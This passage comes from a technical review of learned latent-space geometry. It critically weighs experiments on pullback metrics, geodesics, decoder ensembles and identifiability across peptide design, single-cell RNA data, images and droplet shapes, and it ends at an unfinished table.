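| Path | Length in the decoder's output | Predicted active peptides | Local best peptides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1,602 | 11.7 | 2.5 |
| Geodesic | 1,240 | 18.9 | 6.4 |
| Geodesic drawn towards predicted activity | 1,433 | 22.7 | 12.6 |

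The middle row is the evidence about geometry, because its path does not use the activity predictor. The gain from 11.7 to 18.9 is large, but so are the reported spreads (5.5 and 8.4). The last path optimises the same prediction that the count is based on.

A second comparison started from six peptides and searched around each one, with either an ordinary random walk or one that follows the metric. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the predicted concentration needed to stop *E. coli* growing, so lower is better. These are averages over the six peptides:

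| Random walk | Without suggested mutations | With suggested mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Following the metric | 1.21 | 0.55 |

On its own, the curved walk was no better than the flat one. Combined with the suggested mutations, which also come from the Jacobian, it lowered the predicted concentration by about a further 15 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the mutations.

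The team made 29 of the new peptides and tested them on 19 strains of bacteria, eight of them resistant to several drugs. Every peptide stopped at least one strain at 32 micrograms per millilitre or less, the usual threshold for activity, and 82 per cent did so at 4 micrograms. This is the strongest outside evidence in these studies that a search guided by a decoder's metric finds something real. But the laboratory tested no peptides from the flat walk, so the result supports the procedure as a whole and doesn't isolate the metric's contribution. The activity predictor and the choice of active starting peptides may account for much of the success.

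### Geodesics between cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules of thousands of genes in each cell. The procedure destroys the cell, so researchers sample different cells each day and have to infer how one state leads to another. To test a map of these states, they often leave the cells from an intermediate day out of training, predict them from the remaining days and compare the prediction with the real cells.

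Sun, Liao and colleagues took this approach in *Geometry-Aware Generative Autoencoders for Warped Riemannian Metric Learning* (2024), with a method called GAGA. They estimate distances along the data from random walks between neighbouring cells. They then train an autoencoder so that straight-line distances in its latent space match these estimates, giving more weight to nearby pairs. On simulated cells, the correlation between latent and true distances was 0.65 for clusters and 0.60 for branching paths, compared with 0.35 and 0.43 for a plain autoencoder.

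GAGA pulls its metric back through the encoder, so the metric assigns lengths to steps in the data space according to how far they move the latent point. Away from the data, the encoder's behaviour is arbitrary. Sun and colleagues therefore add a latent coordinate βs(x), where s is close to zero on the data and grows away from them, and β sets its strength. One way to obtain s is to train a network to tell real cells from copies with added noise. The metric becomes

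J_fᵀJ_f + β² J_sᵀJ_s,

where J_f and J_s are the Jacobians of the encoder and of s. The second term works like the σ term in a VAE's expected metric, lengthening steps where s changes.

Sun and colleagues give a proof that the shortest paths stay near the data, but it assumes that the difference in s between a point on the data and a point off them is at least proportional to the distance between the two points. A smooth s cannot meet this condition, because s is close to zero at a point just beside the data, but that point may be far from other points on the data. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. On a noisy torus, the mean squared error of the geodesic lengths was 272 without the extra coordinate and 4.1 with it. Shortest routes through a graph of the data points had an error of 5.0 on the torus, and were more accurate than GAGA on a saddle.

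The test on hidden time points used two public datasets, reduced to 50 or 100 principal components. The score is the average distance the predicted cells would have to move to match the real ones. With 50 components, GAGA scored 23.3 and 19.7 on the two datasets, while the best of nine other methods scored 34.2 and 36.1. The margin was similar with 100 components. GAGA differs from the other methods in more than its metric, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the metric.

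Other results rest only on plots. For embryoid bodies, clusters of stem cells that develop into several tissues, geodesics from stem cells to mature cells appeared to follow the known branches. Sun and colleagues also generated new cells spread evenly over the learned surface, which filled sparse areas and holes in the plot. They attribute these gaps to uneven sampling, but a hole may also mean that no cell passes through those states. The plot is consistent with both explanations.

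### Why gene counts need their own metric

Plain distance suits principal components better than raw gene counts, which are whole numbers, many of them zero, and vary more as a gene becomes more active. VAEs for such data usually give each gene a negative binomial distribution with mean μ and variance μ + μ²/θ, where θ is a constant for the gene. Plain distance treats a change in the mean from 1 to 2 as equal to a change from 100 to 101, although the first is substantial and the second is small relative to the spread of the counts.

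The Fisher-Rao metric, described earlier, solves this. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) derives the pullback for negative binomial decoders:

M(z) = Σ_g θ_g / (μ_g(μ_g + θ_g)) · ∇μ_g ∇μ_gᵀ,

where the sum runs over genes and ∇μ_g is the gradient of gene g's mean with respect to the latent position. The fraction is one divided by the gene's variance, so each gene's change counts in proportion to its own scatter. For θ = 2, going from a mean of 1 to 2 has length 0.63, and going from 100 to 101 has length 0.014.

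The paper's method, FlatVI, trains a VAE so that straight latent lines approximate geodesics under this metric. It adds the average of ‖M(z) − αI‖² to the usual objective, where α is a single learned scale. As Lee and colleagues found with an earlier penalty, the model can lower this one just by spreading out the latent points, which shrinks M and α together. The VAE's prior counteracts this by pulling the points towards the origin.

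On simulated counts for ten genes, the developers checked whether each point's three nearest neighbours were the same by straight-line and by geodesic distance. The overlap was 0.66 without the penalty and 0.80 at its strongest setting, with no loss in reconstruction. At intermediate settings it ranged from 0.63 to 0.77 without rising steadily, so a stronger penalty did not always make the map flatter.

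### Straight lines tested against hidden days

For the test on real cells, the developers used a standard algorithm that moves cells along straight latent lines from one day to the next. They ran it in the latent spaces of FlatVI, an ordinary negative binomial VAE and an autoencoder trained to match distances along the data. The datasets were 18,203 embryoid body cells from five time points and 165,892 mouse cells from 39 time points, recorded while connective-tissue cells turned back into stem cells. The scores give the distance between predicted and real gene activity on the hidden days (lower is better):

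| Model | Embryoid bodies | Mouse cells |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-matching autoencoder | 70.3 | 106.8 |
| Ordinary VAE | 43.4 | 103.3 |
| FlatVI | 42.0 | 97.1 |

FlatVI's decoded scores were 3 and 6 per cent better than the ordinary VAE's. Scores computed between latent points improved more, by 26 and 21 per cent, but they are less reliable because latent distances are in different units for each model. Flattening helped, though far less than one might expect if straight lines in an ordinary VAE's latent space were badly wrong.

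Another check used a dataset of 16,206 developing pancreas cells with six already known final cell types. Random walks that followed the predicted direction of development ended in all six with FlatVI, five with the ordinary VAE and four with the distance-matching autoencoder. This is a single dataset, and FlatVI reached one more cell type than the VAE.

The comparison with GAGA is based on plots of decoded gene activity along paths from immature to mature pancreas cells, using genes known to mark each type. Both methods gave reasonable curves on average, but the paper shows three examples in which GAGA's curves were unstable, too low or too high while FlatVI's followed the real cells. FlatVI also needed less computation, because its paths are straight lines.

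FlatVI assumes that a single shortest path joins any two cell states. This suits cells that mature in one direction but fails for the cell cycle, in which a dividing cell returns to its starting state, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

### Choosing the shape in advance

One can give the latent space the shape the data should have instead of flattening it. *Riemannian Generative Decoder* (Bjerregaard, Hauberg and Krogh, 2025) lets the user pick a surface, such as a sphere or torus for cyclic data or a hyperbolic space for tree-like data. Encoders for such surfaces need probability distributions that are hard to compute, so the method omits the encoder. Training instead adjusts each data point's position directly, along with the decoder, while keeping the point on the surface.

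The metric G then comes from the chosen surface and not from the decoder. To connect the two, Bjerregaard and colleagues add noise to the latent positions during training, with larger steps where G makes distances short. On average, this acts like a penalty of

σ² · trace(G⁻¹JᵀJ),

where σ is the noise level and JᵀJ the decoder's pullback metric. The penalty discourages abrupt changes in the output, but it is smallest for a decoder whose output never changes, so it doesn't make JᵀJ equal to G. Distances on the surface therefore remain an assumption, which one could check by drawing the pullback metric on it.

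One case study maps dividing human cells onto curved surfaces such as a torus. This constraint can itself produce a ring-shaped picture, so the ring is weak evidence for a cycle unless the order of the cells also matches their known stages. On artificial data with a seven-level tree, UMAP separated the groups cleanly but hid how they branched, while a hyperbolic plot showed the branches. The match between latent and true distances improved as the noise rose to about 0.9 and worsened beyond that.

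Human mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, gave a harder test. Bjerregaard and colleagues compared latent distances with the number of differences between sequences. These are the results with one of two reference sequences, where an F1 score of 1 means perfect reconstruction:

| Latent space | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Reconstruction (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no noise | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
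| Hyperbolic, noise 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Hyperbolic, noise 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The hyperbolic space ranked the distances better than the flat space only with strong noise, and it reconstructed the sequences less accurately. With little noise it did worse on all three measures. Since the flat model had no noise, the comparison does not separate the effect of the shape from that of the noise.

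The plots look more convincing than these numbers. Lines from a published family tree of maternal lineages form clear branches in the hyperbolic plot but tangle in the UMAP plot. Bjerregaard and colleagues also see the layout as strongly resembling the lineages' places on a world map, but they leave measuring this to future work.

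## Uncertainty about the decoder and stability under retraining, 2022 to 2026

When Detlefsen and colleagues retrained their protein model five times, geodesic distances varied about half as much between runs as straight-line distances did. Most people who publish a latent plot train the model once, so neither they nor their readers know which parts of the plot would reappear in a second run.

Retraining an autoencoder can produce the same decoded surface in different latent coordinates, which does not affect lengths under the pullback metric. It can also produce a different surface, especially in gaps where no data constrain the decoder, and a metric computed from a single decoder then changes too. Since 2022, researchers have addressed these changes in the surface by using many plausible decoders at once, and have measured how well distances agree between runs.

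### Average length and average squared length

Suppose two decoders fit the data equally well, and one scales the length of a small latent step by a factor of 1 and the other by a factor of 3. The average factor is 2. Under the expected metric, the factor is the square root of the average of 1² and 3², which is √5, or about 2.24. The average length of a step is never greater than its length under the expected metric, and the two are equal only if all the decoders give the step the same length.

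Pouplin, Eklund and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry*, built a metric from the average length itself:

F(Δ) = E‖JΔ‖,

where Δ is the latent step and J the random Jacobian of the decoder. Under the expected metric the same step has length √(E‖JΔ‖²). Adding up F along a curve gives the curve's expected length, so the shortest curves under F are those that are shortest on average. No matrix reproduces F in general, so it is not a Riemannian metric but a Finsler metric, a wider class in which the indicatrix need not be an ellipse. The Randers metric from an earlier section belongs to the same class, but F gives a step the same length forwards and backwards.

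The two lengths are related by

F(Δ) = √(E‖JΔ‖²) / √(1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation of the step's length across decoders, divided by its mean. In the example c is 0.5, and 2.24 / 1.118 gives 2. The gap therefore matters where plausible decoders disagree strongly about the stretch. It also matters when the output has few independent dimensions, because the random contributions of many dimensions average out. For Gaussian process decoders, Pouplin and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of data dimensions.

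The table shows the worst case, a step far from the data where every slope has mean 0 and variance 1:

| Independent data dimensions | Length under the expected metric | Average length F | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 8% |
| 20 | 4.47 | 4.42 | 1.2% |
| 784 | 28.00 | 27.99 | 0.03% |

For images or gene counts, the choice between the expected metric and F hardly affects a map, unless the outputs are so strongly correlated that they amount to a handful of independent ones. With three data dimensions, it can change which path is shortest. If the route along the data has length 1.70 and a short cut takes one such step through an empty region, the shortest path follows the data under the expected metric but crosses the empty region under F. A reader who wants paths to avoid regions without data may therefore prefer the expected metric, even though F gives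 the average length exactly.

Neither metric gives the average distance between two points. Suppose two routes connect them, with lengths of 1 and 3 under one decoder and 3 and 1 under the other. The shortest distance is 1 under each decoder, so the average distance is 1, but each route has an average length of 2. The average distance describes how far apart the points are if one of the decoders is right, while the average length describes a single path drawn on a map before anyone knows which decoder that is.

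### Several decoders behind one encoder

A Gaussian process gives a distribution over decoders, but a trained neural network is a single decoder. Earlier work addressed this with the radial basis function network, which makes σ rise away from the data. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* instead trains one encoder with several decoders that start from different random weights. For each mini-batch, the algorithm picks one decoder at random and updates it together with the encoder.

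The shared encoder gives all the decoders the same latent coordinates, so one can compare their outputs point by point. The ensemble does not include uncertainty about the encoder because the encoder is used to fit the model but is not part of it.

On images of three handwritten digits, the team shaded the latent plane by the decoders' disagreement, measured at each latent point as the standard deviation of each pixel across the ensemble, averaged over pixels. Disagreement generally grew with distance from the encoded images, although nothing in the training was designed to produce this. Decoders fitted to the same images have similar outputs near the encodings of those images but extrapolate differently elsewhere.

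### How disagreement lengthens a path

The obvious approach is to average the metric JᵀJ over the ensemble's decoders. For a chain of latent points, this means decoding each pair of neighbouring points with the same decoder, squaring the difference and averaging over the ensemble. The resulting geodesics did not follow the data as closely as the team had hoped. The team suspects that the ensemble underestimates model uncertainty because all its members train on the same data.

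The formula suggests another reason. If two decoders differ by a constant amount throughout an empty region, their slopes there are equal, so the disagreement does not affect the average of JᵀJ. Suppose one output is 0 for both decoders where there is data, but in the middle of a gap it is 0.5 for one decoder and −0.5 for the other. The disagreement lengthens a path through the gap only where the outputs separate and where they meet again. The expected metric of a VAE has the same weakness where σ is high but constant.

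The method therefore decodes the two neighbouring points with two decoders, drawn independently of each other. The energy of a chain z₀, z₁, …, z_T becomes

Σᵢ E‖f_θ(zᵢ₊₁) − f_θ′(zᵢ)‖²,

where θ and θ′ stand for the two random draws. Each step contributes the squared change in the average output plus the variance of the outputs at both ends. In the example, half of the draws pair the two different decoders, whose outputs are 1 apart, so every step inside the gap contributes 0.5 even if nothing changes along it. Twenty steps contribute 10. Near the data the decoders agree, and the extra terms are close to zero.

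This is the sum that Yang and colleagues minimised in 2018, with the spread between decoders in place of σ. It has the same drawback, since forty steps inside the gap would contribute 20 instead of 10. The paper justifies the change by showing that, in a Gaussian process, the outputs at two latent points become less correlated as the points move apart. But outputs at neighbouring points on a fine chain are highly correlated, so the independent draws add a penalty on uncertain regions rather than approximate the expected metric.

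### Ensembles against the older variance network

The team compared the ensemble with a VAE whose radial basis function network had 10 centres. They trained each kind of model from 30 random seeds and measured the geodesic distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each trained model. For each pair they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 30 distances divided by their mean. This measure has no units, so it can be compared across methods whose distances are on different scales.

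Ensemble distances varied less on three digits, all ten digits and pictures of clothing with two latent dimensions, and on ten digits with 50 latent dimensions. The paper reports histograms and paired t-statistics, which were between −15 and −17 for the two-dimensional models and −6.5 for the 50-dimensional one. With 100 pairs, a t-statistic of −16.8 means the average reduction was about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the paired differences, compared with about 0.65 times in 50 dimensions. The statistics overstate the certainty somewhat, because the 100 pairs come from the same trained models and are not independent.

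Distances from the older network should vary widely, because they depend heavily on how wide a gap is in latent coordinates, and that width changes with every run.

A low coefficient of variation does not show that the distances are right. If the reported distances come from the same sum as the energy, disagreement between the ensemble's decoders may also set a minimum distance, which lowers the coefficient if it is similar in every run but carries no information about the images. For example, with 20 steps and a disagreement term of 0.01 per step, each step has a length of at least √0.01 = 0.1, so even two coinciding points would be 2 apart.

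### Why equally good models agree on distances

Syrota and colleagues turned the coordinate argument into a theorem about models that fit equally well. A quantity is identifiable if all models that produce the same distribution of data give it the same value. Latent coordinates fail this test, and the theorem establishes that geodesic distances pass it under four conditions on a family of smooth decoders:

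- The latent space is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- Every decoder is injective, so no two latent points decode to the same output.
- The columns of the Jacobian are linearly independent everywhere.
- All the decoders in the family trace out the same surface in the data space.

A further assumption is that two models with the same distribution of noisy data also have the same distribution of decoder outputs before noise is added.

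The proof starts from the fact that an injective decoder has an inverse on its own surface. Call the two decoders f_a and f_b. One can take a latent point of the first model, decode it with f_a, and look up the latent point of the second model that decodes to the same output. This gives a map between the latent spaces,

A(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z)).

The first three conditions make each decoder a smooth, invertible function onto its surface, which cannot cross itself. Since the two surfaces are the same, A is also smooth and invertible. Xi and Bloem-Reddy had shown that any relabelling between two equally good models must agree with A almost everywhere. Because f_a(z) = f_b(A(z)), the two models differ only in how they label points on the surface. As the first section showed, relabelling preserves the length of steps, so it also preserves the lengths of curves and shortest paths.

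Angles, areas and curvature are also preserved. The average point of a dataset, meaning the point with the smallest mean squared distance to the data, is preserved if it is unique. The latent axes are not preserved, so the theorem does not support interpreting an axis as an independent factor.

Syrota and colleagues stress that identifiability alone is not enough. For example, a distance that puts every pair of different points 1 apart is the same for every model, but it is useless. The pullback metric is informative because it measures change in the data. However, the theorem takes the ambient metric as given, and a different choice of units would give different distances that are just as identifiable.

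### What the conditions exclude

The theorem's conditions exclude some simple cases, such as a one-dimensional latent space fitted to data on a unit circle. One model can map an interval onto the circle with a tiny gap at 0 degrees, and another can do the same with the gap at 180 degrees. Both decoders are injective and fit nearly all the data. However, the points at 10 and 350 degrees are 5.93 apart in the first model, where the path between them must go the long way round, and 0.35 apart in the second. The theorem does not apply because the two decoded curves differ slightly at the gaps. Closing a gap completely would make both ends of the interval decode to the same point, so the decoder would no longer be injective.

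Gaps in the data cause a similar difficulty. The theorem compares models that produce exactly the same distribution of data, including the rare outputs between clusters. Real training sets contain few or no such outputs, so two models can have nearly equal training scores but different surfaces between the clusters. The distance between the clusters may then differ between the models.

Syrota and colleagues regard injectivity as the only condition that is hard to meet in practice. Normalizing flows and diffusion models satisfy it, but an ordinary VAE decoder may not. Shao and colleagues checked the Jacobian after training, but checking it point by point would not detect two distant latent points that decode to the same output.

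### Thirty retrained models

The theorem predicts that geodesic distances vary less under retraining than straight-line latent distances. Syrota and colleagues tested this with the same design as the ensemble paper, using 30 seeds, 100 fixed pairs of test images and the coefficient of variation for each pair. They represented each geodesic as a straight line plus a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and used ensembles of eight decoders with independent draws.

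The experiments used one model that met all the conditions and one that might not. The first was an autoencoder with two latent dimensions, trained on three classes of digits. It was built from invertible layers, which make its decoder injective. The second was an ordinary convolutional VAE with 64 latent dimensions, trained on photographs of celebrities. Its decoder's Jacobian was confirmed to have independent columns, but the decoder could not be guaranteed to be injective.

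In both cases the coefficients of variation for geodesic distances had a lower average and a narrower spread, with t-statistics of −8.6 for the digits and −22.3 for the faces. The null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less, so the published p-values of 1.00 mean that the tests found no evidence against it. A test of the opposite hypothesis would have rejected it decisively. As in the ensemble paper, the results appear as histograms and test statistics, with no single number for how much steadier a typical distance becomes.

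On the faces, images decoded along the geodesic and along the straight latent line looked almost the same, but the distances clearly differed in stability. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from measuring length in the decoder's output, and less from bending the path.

The coefficient of variation is also affected by changes that do not matter to someone reading a map. If one run doubled every latent distance, the coefficients would rise even though the relative positions were unchanged. Detlefsen and colleagues avoided this in their protein study by first scaling each set of distances to the same mean. Comparing the ranking of distances between runs would also remove the effect.

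All 30 models in each test share an architecture, so they share a bias towards certain surfaces. Hauberg's autoencoder on circle data produced nearly straight paths across the hole, and a retrained copy with the same smoothness would probably do so again, giving distances that are reproducible but wrong. Retraining can reveal that a distance is unreliable, but checking whether a stable distance is correct requires data with known geometry or evidence from outside the model.

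### Comparing separately trained models

Two models place the same images at different latent coordinates, so one cannot overlay their plots. Moschella and colleagues' relative representations describe each point by its similarity to a fixed set of reference images, called anchors, which both models have encoded. They originally measured similarity by the angle between latent vectors. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the angle with distances measured through the decoder. With ten anchors, every image becomes a list of ten distances, and lists from different models can be compared directly.

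Computing a geodesic to every anchor would take too long, so Yu and colleagues instead measure the decoded length of the straight latent line to each one. This length is never less than the geodesic distance. With eight steps and ten anchors, the method takes about 80 decodings per image and no optimisation. They compared decoded energies along the straight lines with those along optimised geodesics for 100 images each of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and found rank correlations of 0.99 and 1.00.

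The short cut weakens the theoretical guarantee. A given curve has the same length in any coordinates, but a line that is straight in one latent space is generally not straight in another. In the trough from the first section, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is under 1 per cent longer than the straight line between the same two data points after unrolling. The difference can be larger where the decoder bends more. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation gets worse in such regions, which typically lie far from the data.

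The first test used pairs of autoencoders trained from different starting weights. Both models in a pair encoded the same 10,000 test images. For each image in one model, the images in the other were ranked by how closely their lists of distances matched that image's list. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct image always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On digits, clothing and colour photographs, the decoder-based lists reached their best score with few anchors. They scored higher than angles or a linear map fitted to the anchors, and their scores depended less on the choice of anchors.

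They then used the matches to fit a linear map from one latent space to the other, starting from only five anchors. This let them encode an image with one autoencoder and decode it with the other. The example reconstructions were almost perfect, while those from rival methods were visibly worse.

A further test used large pretrained image networks, which have no decoder. Yu and colleagues trained small networks on top of them, and either took distances between the class scores or used a network trained to recognise each individual image. These are averages over all pairs of models, where 1 is the best possible score:

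| Test | Angles | Distances in class scores | Distances from recognising individual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the same image, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Finding the same image, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Classifying after swapping encoders, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Classifying after swapping encoders, ImageNet | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, distances in class scores gave the best classification but the worst search for individual images, because they mostly don't reflect differences within a class. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, angles gave slightly better classification than both kinds of distance. Results varied a lot between pairs of models, with standard deviations of about 0.15 to 0.17 for classification on ImageNet, so the gaps of 0.05 to 0.07 there are weak evidence.

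### A surface that needs several maps

A torus, the surface of a doughnut, closes up in two directions, and no single flat map can cover it without a tear or an overlap. A decoder with two latent numbers therefore has the circle problem in both directions. Two training runs can cut the torus in different places, so points on opposite sides of a cut can be far apart in one map and close together in the other, even if both decoders fit the data well.

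*Atlas Gaussian processes on restricted domains and point clouds* avoids the cut by learning several overlapping maps, as in an atlas of the Earth. In its torus example, an algorithm divides 625 points into eight overlapping subsets. Each subset gets its own two-dimensional map, learned by either a GP-LVM or an autoencoder, and its own metric. When a path enters an overlap, the method decodes the current point onto the torus, finds its position on the neighbouring map and continues from there. The paper uses this procedure to simulate random paths for a regression method.

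The function A from the identifiability theorem, applied to a patch of the surface, converts one map to the next. Where two learned maps overlap, they describe the same piece of the torus, so a short path there should have the same length in both. Comparing these lengths would also test the learned metric on real data, where the true surface is unknown.

On a torus, one can also check a magnification map against the known surface areas, which do not depend on the latent coordinates as the map's shading does. If the ring has radius 2 and the tube radius 1, the outer half of the surface has an area of about 52 and the inner half about 27. Integrating the magnification factor over the latent regions that hold the outer and inner points should give these two areas in every run, whatever the plots look like.

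### Differences that disappear between seeds

Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, compare versions of one autoencoder on the outlines of 301,539 inkjet droplets. They convert each outline into a list of 320 numbers, chosen so that the angle between two lists measures how different the shapes are. The autoencoder compresses each list to two or five latent numbers, and an extra training term keeps similar shapes close together in the latent space.

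The study compared five distance measures for deciding which shapes are neighbours. Three give exactly the same neighbours, because each increases with the angle between two shapes. The other two produce graphs that share only 50 and 39 per cent of their links with the standard graph. All five are distances in the data space, not pullback metrics, so the study is only indirectly relevant to the metric, in that it shows how much a learned map changes between seeds.

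The study trained every version from three random seeds and counted a difference as significant only if it exceeded two pooled standard deviations. None of the 52 comparisons with the standard version reached this threshold, and the largest difference was 85 per cent of it. For example, agreement between clusters on the map and clusters of the shapes themselves, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged between 0.82 and 0.88 for the five measures, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.02 to 0.06. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is typically off by about half, so the study can rule out large effects but not small ones.

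Hashemi and colleagues decoded a regular grid of latent points for each of three training seeds and counted the outlines that crossed themselves. The counts were 13, 33 and 12 with the standard distance, and 2, 23 and 18 with cosine distance. With the first seed alone, cosine distance would misleadingly appear to give a sixfold improvement, although both versions use the same neighbours and nearly identical weights.

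They also tested pullback geodesics as one of several ways to fill in missing frames of a filmed droplet. In the main model, latent geodesics had an error of 0.222, with a standard deviation of 0.124 between seeds, while a simpler path fitted piece by piece had an error of 0.136, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Two random droplets differ by 1.06 on this scale. The difference between the two methods is not significant because the geodesic results varied so much between seeds. In two variants of the model, the geodesics were steadier and had errors of 0.152 and 0.156, still higher than those of the simpler path.

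Larger effects survived retraining. With five latent dimensions, removing the neighbour term lowered the agreement between clusters from 0.78 to 0.06. Using a penalty that pushes the decoder towards a scaled isometry instead also gave only 0.06. The width of a gap on the map was less robust. When a droplet breaks in two, its position jumps, and the jump was 620, 225 or 71 times as long as a normal step, depending on the strength of the neighbour term.

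### Data with more dimensions than the map

A flat map may leave out part of the data even with perfect training. Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences*, analyses a simplified VAE in which every class has a single typical image and the decoder is optimal for the given encoder. With two equally common classes, the decoder blends one typical image into the other across a narrow wall.

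The model explains why straight-line distances between classes contain so little information. If the images in one pair of classes differ 3.2 times as much as those in another pair that is already well separated, the formulas put the first pair's centres at most about 3 per cent further apart on the plot. The prior limits the overall spread, so the extra dissimilarity goes mostly into narrower clouds and a steeper wall. The pullback distance between the centres, however, is practically the full difference between the typical images in both cases. But as Kalinin points out, a geodesic between two classes must cross the wall that separates them. The images along it may be blends that correspond to nothing real.

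Kalinin finds that when the data vary in more ways than the map has coordinates, the model either suppresses the weakest factor, mixes it with another or folds it into a coordinate already in use. A linear factor within a class is suppressed if its variance in the data is below βσ², where σ² is the decoder's noise variance and β is the weight of the penalty that pulls latent points towards the prior. A training setting such as β can therefore affect whether a real source of variation appears on the map.

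The metric cannot recover a suppressed factor, because the decoder's output does not change with that factor. Suppose the data fill a cube with sides of length 1 and the map has two coordinates. Dropping any one of the three directions gives the same reconstruction error, so different runs may drop different directions. Two data points at opposite ends of one edge are then 1 apart in some runs and 0 apart in others. The identifiability theorem does not help, since the runs learn different surfaces.

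In a folded map, one latent coordinate runs back and forth through two factors, like a line of text that reverses direction at every margin. Kalinin's formula for the best number of strands is √(2A), where A is the variance of the added factor divided by 2βσ². For A = 8 this gives four strands, which would be 0.25 apart on a square with sides of length 1. Two data points on neighbouring strands, at the end away from the turn, would be 0.25 apart in the data but 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25 apart along the decoder's curve. The pullback distance would be nine times the distance in the data, although it would be correct for the surface the model had learned.

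Trained networks rarely fold this neatly. Kalinin's two-dimensional VAEs with three artificial factors usually lost the third factor or mixed it with the other two. A VAE trained on randomly rotated images of the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8 also mixed factors. The four digits formed nested rings, with average radii from 0.40 for the 0s to 2.24 for the 1s, so both coordinates depended on orientation and digit. In a model trained only on 0s, the decoder's output matched an image and its upside-down version about equally well, so the map no longer showed which way up the digit was.

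According to Kalinin, a map needs at least m + s − 1 latent dimensions to keep m continuous factors and s classes separate at a place where all the classes meet. Two dimensions are enough for one factor and two neighbouring classes. If three classes meet and each varies in one continuous way, such as size or orientation, the map needs three dimensions, so a two-dimensional plot has to drop or combine something there.

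## Metrics pulled back from a task, 2021 to 2026

A two-dimensional map usually has to drop some of the variation in the data, and what it can safely drop depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know why a classifier labels one image a 1 and another a 7 does not need to see every way the images vary. A task metric measures a small latent step by how much it changes the output of a classifier or other task model. *Pulling back information geometry* used the same construction for decoders, with a distribution over data in place of class probabilities. The next section covers the use of task metrics inside vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network.

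### The Fisher metric of a two-class classifier

Take a single latent number z and a classifier that gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid of z. Here z is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a yes-or-no outcome, the Fisher-Rao metric gives a small change dp the squared length dp²/(p(1 − p)). A change from 0.98 to 0.99 is therefore longer than one from 0.50 to 0.51. The slope of the sigmoid is dp/dz = p(1 − p), so the metric on z is

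M(z) = (p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p).

Integrating √M along the axis from the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, to any other point gives the length between them, arcsin(2p − 1).

| Probability p | Latent position z | Metric p(1 − p) | Length from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 1.37 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 1.55 |

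The latent interval from p = 0.01 to p = 0.99 is 9.19 units long, but its Fisher-Rao length is only 2.74. Half of that length falls in the middle third of the latent interval. The infinite stretch beyond p = 0.99 adds only 0.2, and the Fisher-Rao distance between any two points on the axis is never more than π, about 3.14.

The length does not depend on how steep the classifier is. With p = sigmoid(10z), the metric peaks at 25 instead of 0.25 and the same change in p takes only 0.92 latent units, but the length is still 2.74.

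### What a calm region means

Bright regions on a map of this metric show where the classifier's output changes fast, not where the classifier is unsure or lacks data. If the log-odds were zero throughout a region, the classifier would give both classes a probability of one half there, yet the metric would be zero. Now suppose all the training data lie between z = −5 and z = 5. At z = 20 the classifier is almost certain of its answer and the metric is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, whether or not that answer is right.

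Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, computed the same metric directly on the pixels of handwritten digits and moved a test image only in directions that left the classifier's output almost unchanged. The digit turned into noise that no person could read, but the classifier kept giving its original class a high probability. They also found that the metric shrinks towards the end of training, as small changes to an image stop affecting the prediction, so they used a partly trained network for their other experiments.

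The bright band at the boundary was already known. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) credit Nayebi and Ganguli with showing in 2017 that the Fisher metric of a classifier's outputs has such a band, and add that this is in some sense bound to happen if the classifier gets its answers right. They measured stretching in the hidden layers, where nothing forces it, and found that trained networks magnified areas near the boundary there too.

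### Sending the metric through both networks

A decoder with well-behaved uncertainty can supply what the classifier leaves out. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, combined the two to search for counterfactuals. Let h be the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer and J_h their Jacobian. The matrix J_hᵀJ_h then serves as the ambient metric, and a VAE's decoder pulls it back to the latent space:

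M(z) = J_μᵀ(J_hᵀJ_h)J_μ + J_σᵀ(J_hᵀJ_h)J_σ.

Pegios and colleagues expect J_hᵀJ_h to be large near the decision boundary. The second term makes the metric large at the edge of the data, provided that σ rises there, which they ensured with a radial basis function network. Both terms contain J_h, so this effect weakens wherever the hidden activations level off.

Each step of the search follows M⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the classifier's loss. Multiplying by M⁻¹ shortens the step in directions that the metric stretches, and this makes the direction of the search independent of the latent coordinates. The table gives results after 150 steps on two public datasets, one of census records and one of credit records. The distance is from the counterfactual to the nearest training record, where lower is better:

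| Search method | Census: distance | Census: label changed | Credit: distance | Credit: label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
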